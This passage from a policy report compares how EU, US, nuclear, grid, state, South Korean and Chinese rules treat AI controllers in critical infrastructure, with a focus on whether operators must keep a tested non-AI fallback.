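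The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A laws and become part of the product's assessment, but most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by Section B laws. The Commission must instead add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that are equivalent to the Act's rules on robustness, oversight, quality management and incident reporting. Until machinery has its own standards for AI, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

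Boilers usually fall under a separate law on pressure equipment, which remains in Section A. The AI Act's requirements could therefore apply directly to an AI system that trips a power station's boiler, but through the Machinery Regulation to a similar system that trips a turbine. If a system covered by Section A also falls under Annex III, the provider follows the procedure in the product law.

The Omnibus contains no such rule for Section B. An AI system that protects a pump in a waterworks could be high-risk both as part of a machine and as a safety component of critical infrastructure. The amended Act limits which articles apply to systems that are high-risk as part of a machine, but does not clearly state whether a system in both categories must still meet the duties for critical infrastructure. It would help if the Commission settled this in its final guidelines.

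Telecom equipment has a clearer exclusion. Some radio products need a third-party assessment only because they might interfere with other users of the spectrum. Under the new paragraph 1c of Article 6, an assessment required only for that reason does not make the product's AI high-risk, as long as the interference does not affect health and safety.

### When the duties begin

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III systems and by a year for AI in regulated products, because standards and national authorities were not ready.

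| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The new definition of a safety component takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III systems, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products; the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

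According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald, an Annex III system already in use before 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the high-risk requirements unless its design changes significantly or public authorities use it. The exemption also covers further units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A water company that is not a public authority could therefore install an AI controller in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting those requirements.

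How long the exemption would last depends on what counts as a change of design. Adding a function, such as the power to trigger a shutdown, should qualify. Routine retraining on recent data is harder to judge, because it may change the network's behaviour without changing its structure. An operator who expects to retrain the controller regularly would be unwise to rely on the exemption, and should ask the supplier before purchase who will carry out the assessment if the exemption ends.

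## Guidance from security agencies, sector regulators and other legislatures

The most direct official call for a non-AI fallback is in guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, published in December 2025. Their partners were the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies cannot enforce the guidance, and a disclaimer makes all of it voluntary. Regulators and legislatures can impose duties, but most of their rules on AI in infrastructure let the operator decide whether to have a fallback and how to design it.

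### What the security agencies recommend

The agencies want operators to have failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They also want operators to set thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI's output, and to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop.

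The agencies' firmest guidance is that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false data. The warning concerns functional safety, so it does not clearly cover a language model that proposes a cheaper pumping schedule. The agencies expect language models to work mainly on business networks, using data exported from the plant, while smaller predictive models run closer to the equipment.

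They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no standing connection into the plant. This works well for AI that only advises, but an AI controller has to send commands to the plant, so its operator still needs the no-bypass rule described earlier. When buying equipment, operators should negotiate the right to switch off AI features and ask whether the equipment can run without the vendor's cloud. The fallback should not depend on a cloud service.

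The agencies recommend testing the AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. They want emergency procedures to explain how to bypass or replace a failed AI system. But their testing advice concerns the AI, and they set no schedule for testing the fallback.

Operators who follow the advice on thresholds have to work out the numbers themselves. In the agencies' fictional example, a company uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets include 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, but the example doesn't give a level of performance at which the company should stop using the AI.

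Choosing that level is hard, partly because real faults are rare. The agencies advise operators to compare the rates of false and real alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 35,000 decisions a year, catches all ten real faults and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. It would transfer control to the fallback about 360 times a year, about 350 of them unnecessarily. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would cut unnecessary transfers to about 35, but a less sensitive monitor might miss some of the ten faults.

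The limit on active control is also vague. The agencies suggest using safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors to decide when a person should step in, but nobody can step in quickly enough in a control loop as fast as the microgrid's. Human oversight of such a loop can only take the form described under the EU AI Act, with limits set beforehand and a way to turn the AI off.

The term "non-AI" is also unclear. The agencies define AI to include ladder logic and some safety instrumented systems, which they class as AI that does not use machine learning. Taken literally, this would disqualify an ordinary PLC as a non-AI fallback. The agencies can hardly have meant that, since they aim the guidance at machine learning and language models and elsewhere recommend falling back to "traditional automation". But an operator who writes "non-AI fallback" into a contract should define it,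 for instance as a controller with rules written by engineers and no learned component. The EU AI Act avoids the problem by excluding such controllers from its definition of AI.

### Nuclear regulators and the simplest technology

The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC) considered the gated design in more detail in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They describe the paper as neither a requirement nor guidance. If one of them accepts an AI system, the others may still refuse it.

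The regulators classify AI by how serious its failure would be and how independently it acts. Where failure could be serious but people have time to check the output, as with AI that helps design a safety system, they call for a robust verification process. AI-optimised control may leave too little time for people to check, in which case either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must deal with its failures.

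For many applications, the regulators suggest using the simplest possible technology alongside the AI to stop unknown failures from causing harm. The argument for a gate is essentially that an operator may be able to trust the overall architecture without trusting the AI if conventional systems limit what the AI can receive and send.

The regulators' version, a fixed limit on the AI's commands, works best when every output in the permitted range is safe, but many plants have no such range. In the water tank example, leaving the pump off is safe at 2.6 metres but unsafe at 2.2, so a fixed limit would have to forbid leaving it off at any level. A gate whose limits depend on the state of the plant gives the AI more freedom but, unlike a fixed limit, needs accurate measurements and a model of the plant.

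The regulators rely on architecture mainly because no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail within a system. They also consider it impossible to gain significant assurance about most AI systems from testing alone. The formula for test records given earlier is consistent with this view, because it depends on realistic trials and the regulators consider performance outside a laboratory difficult to demonstrate.

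Their paper also describes a problem that a gate would miss. An AI system analyses maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends dropping some tasks. With less maintenance, the turbine trips more often, which trips the reactor and places extra demands on its protection system. As with the boiler optimiser, the AI has weakened a safety system indirectly. But this AI never sends a command to the plant, so the operator can catch the problem only by reviewing the maintenance plan or counting trips.

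The regulators list questions for developers about the transfer of control, but do not answer them: who notices that a person needs to step in, how that person takes over, and when the AI may have control back. They warn that people may stop watching a system that usually works, and are then no longer an effective backup. They also accept that a fallback may not be enough, because in some applications the consequences of failure may be too severe to justify using AI, or conventional equipment may be unable to intervene effectively.

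### The NRC's search for gaps

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also examined whether its existing rules are adequate for AI. In a study for the agency published in October 2024, the Southwest Research Institute reviewed NRC regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. In a summary updated in November 2026, the NRC describes the framework as generally sufficient, but the study found potential gaps in 71 guides, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

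Both descriptions can be true because the guides are more detailed than the regulations. Most regulations require an action to be completed without specifying that a person must do it, whereas many guides imply that a technician will. The study found few regulations that directly prevent the use of AI for calculations. The exceptions are rules that call for physics-based models of a reactor's emergency cooling and of fracture toughness.

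Grosvenor and colleagues cite the study for a general expectation that physics-based models be used in safety-significant roles, which is broader than the two exceptions. They also claim that guidance in nuclear power and other fields "now requires" the pattern their own system follows. That is too strong, because the study makes recommendations and the three regulators' joint paper imposes no requirements. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge that their sources differ in status and do not form one certification regime.

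Several of the gaps concern the fallback. According to the study, any AI in a safety system would be expected to undergo full testing before operation, including tests of software malfunction and fail-safe design. The study describes a fail-safe design as one that should recognise inputs very different from the training data, detect abnormal outputs and stop errors from spreading. It leaves open whether AI systems should have a switch for handing control to operators, and whether operator training should cover only the controls that people still use. Operators given only this narrower training would soon be unable to use the switch.

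Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that a working group of NRC staff compared nine ways to respond to these findings. The study had recommended a pilot programme and guidance on fail-safe design, data quality and testing for rare events. The working group preferred various forms of guidance, from a desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. The options it considered less desirable were new rulemaking, leaving everything unchanged, relying on outside standards and revising the existing guides one by one.

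This approach suits the technology's present use. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that nuclear plants were using AI only for purposes unrelated to safety. It also favours guidance over new regulations, to encourage development without adding uncertainty. But Dennis acknowledges that until guidance exists, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete.

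The need may become more pressing with microreactors, small reactors that could operate with very few staff. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the NRC anticipates autonomous operation in Part 57, its proposed 2026 rule for microreactors. If nobody is on site, the first fallback needs to be automatic and able to keep the plant safe until people arrive.

The NRC's other recent AI work is less directly related to plant control. It is working with French and German organisations on a method for using language-processing software in regulatory tasks such as classifying event reports. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, so anyone following this work will also need to search for the new term. Both terms refer to the same technologies.

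### Electricity rules that already apply

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces in the United States. FERC has dealt with AI mainly as a source of electricity demand from data centres, and NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for the US Department of Energy, focus on how AI could improve reliability. Neither body's best-known work on AI is about AI that controls the grid.

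Texas RE, one of six regional bodies that monitor compliance with NERC's standards, is more cautious. In a March 2026 talk, Texas RE's Faruk Dziho described AI as a moderate risk. He said that people should review AI's recommendations and that companies should fit AI into their existing compliance programmes, but he did not identify the standards that apply.

One of his teaching examples shows why the review is necessary. He trained a model to identify buses at risk of abnormal voltage in a distribution grid from a single snapshot. It classified 84 per cent of 45 test buses correctly but missed five of the 21 at risk. The model could help an operator decide where to look first, but if a company used it as a gate, it would wrongly pass almost a quarter of the dangerous cases.

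Several existing NERC standards would bind a utility that connected an AI controller to the high-voltage grid, although NERC did not write them with AI in mind.

| Standard | What the utility must do | Effect on an AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Identify systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes | Probably covers AI that sends setpoints to large generators, but not AI that plans next month's maintenance |
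| CIP-005 | Protect the more important systems behind a controlled network boundary | Closes many routes around a gate and makes cloud-based control harder |
| CIP-010 | Track software changes and check that they do not weaken security | A new version may need a security check, but not evidence that its decisions are safe |
| PER-003 | Staff real-time control-room positions with certified operators | AI cannot replace the certified operator, who need not approve every automatic command |
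| EOP-008 | Plan for the loss of a control centre and test the backup every year | Requires a tested fallback for the control centre, but not specifically for the AI |

EOP-008 is the most relevant to the fallback. The utility must be able to bring its backup into full operation within two hours. It must test this annually by timing the transition and then running on the backup for at least two continuous hours. These requirements are far more specific than anything the security agencies recommend for AI.

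But a utility could pass the test without a fallback for its AI. If the backup centre runs the same AI software as the main one, a flaw in that software will affect both. The standard is designed for events such as a fire or a communications failure, and identical software in a second building protects well against these. For the test to cover an AI failure, the utility would have to switch the AI off in both centres.

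The standards also apply mainly to equipment operating at 100 kilovolts or more, so the local feeder in Xia's experiment would generally fall outside them. State regulators and utilities set most of the requirements for such feeders. A company could therefore connect an AI controller to many small solar plants under much looser rules than apply to one large generator.

### State laws and NIST's framework

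Montana was an early state to legislate specifically on AI that controls critical infrastructure. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly restricts the state's power to limit people's use of computers, but it also requires deployers to develop a reasonable risk management policy when a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The policy must take account of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an international standard or another recognised framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

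The enacted law does not require a fallback, and it requires the risk policy after the company has deployed the system, when changing the design is usually most expensive. The bill as introduced would have required companies to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test annually a risk policy that included a fallback mechanism. Legislators removed those duties before passing the bill, so summaries based on the original text describe obligations that Montana companies do not have.

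Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have also put forward right-to-compute measures. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 833, instead proposed that state agencies running critical infrastructure have a person monitor their AI systems in real time and approve each action before it takes effect. Such a human gate could work for changes to a reservoir's release schedule, but it would exclude AI from any control loop too fast for a person to follow.

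By referring to NIST's framework, Montana's law restores some of what the legislature removed, but only as advice. In the 2023 framework, NIST recommends that organisations have ways to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system that performs inconsistently with its intended use. It also recommends showing that a system can fail safely, particularly outside the conditions it was designed for. A company that considered this advice and decided against a fallback might still satisfy Montana's law if its policy was reasonable.

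The framework covers every kind of AI, from hiring software to power-plant control, but a hiring tool is much easier to switch off than a grid controller. NIST has proposed a version for critical infrastructure, which could make the advice more specific. A preliminary draft from December 2025 applies NIST's cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI, so it is more relevant to protecting the verification gate than to deciding whether the fallback controller can run the plant.

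### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, which include energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities. Companies responsible for such systems must have a risk management plan, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records of their safety measures. They must also explain the AI's results as far as technically feasible.

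Human supervision could include the power to switch to a conventional controller, but the Act does not specifically require such a controller. Its duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer AI-based products and services. A waterworks that buys an AI controller for its own pumps may count as a user, which would leave most of the responsibility with the supplier. This is awkward for a fallback because the waterworks owns the pumps, employs the operators and knows whether the old control system still works.

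Enforcement is likely to be mild at first. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. An outage would cost a power company far more than the fine, so the Act's influence will probably come more from its planning and documentation duties than from the penalty.

China's main policy on AI in energy promotes its use. In September 2025, the country's economic planning commission and its energy administration set a target of deploying at least five specialised large models across the industry by 2027. Security rules for power monitoring systems, whose revised version took effect in January 2025, constrain AI controllers more. Power companies must use dedicated isolation devices to separate the network that controls production from their management networks. An AI model on an office network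 or in a public cloud would therefore have no ordinary connection for commanding a generator. This separation helps prevent the AI from bypassing a verification gate, but it does not determine what should control the generator if an AI inside the protected network fails.

### How the regimes compare

The table compares the regimes on four points, with the EU AI Act included for reference.

| Regime | Is a fallback required? | Must it be non-AI? | Who verifies it? | Must it be tested? |
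|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint security guidance | Recommended | Yes, or manual | The operator | No schedule |
| Joint nuclear paper | Suggested for serious risks | No, but simple technology is preferred | The operator, with review by the national regulator | No specific test |
| NERC standard EOP-008 | Yes, for loss of a control centre | No | The utility, subject to compliance audits | Every year, for at least two hours |
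| Montana's Right to Compute Act | No | No | Nobody | No |
| NIST's AI framework | Recommends a way to disengage the AI | No | The organisation using it | Regular safety evaluation recommended |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Not expressly | No | No specific verifier | No specific test |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, but a backup is one way to show robustness | No | Usually the provider | No separate test of the backup |

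None of these regimes requires an AI controller to have a tested, non-AI fallback. The security agencies recommend this kind of fallback but have no power to enforce it. NERC can require a test, but its standard concerns the loss of a control centre.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice open. A data centre that can tolerate an hour of inefficient cooling does not need the same fallback as a regional grid, and a law prescribing one design could soon be out of date. The nuclear regulators' approach allows for these differences by requiring each operator to justify a design for its own plant.

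That flexibility depends on someone competent examining the justification. Nuclear operators have a specialist regulator that can refuse permission, but a small water company in Montana can write its own policy and need not show that its pumps would keep running without the AI. A better rule for such companies could let them choose the technology but require them to show, at regular intervals and with the AI disconnected, that the plant can maintain a stated minimum service for a stated time.

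EOP-008 shows that such a rule is practical, since grid operators already measure their transition times and run their backups every year. Its two-hour minimum would be too short for an AI controller, so the rule should require trials closer to the multi-day seasonal ones recommended earlier.

Operators can adopt this standard without waiting for a law. A utility could write the security agencies' recommendations into its purchasing contract, define "non-AI" there, and require the supplier to take part in a yearly test at every site with the AI switched off. Doing so might also help the utility after an accident, because even voluntary guidance can influence what a court or an insurer considers reasonable care. A company that had ignored the advice of nine agencies in seven countries would have to justify that decision.
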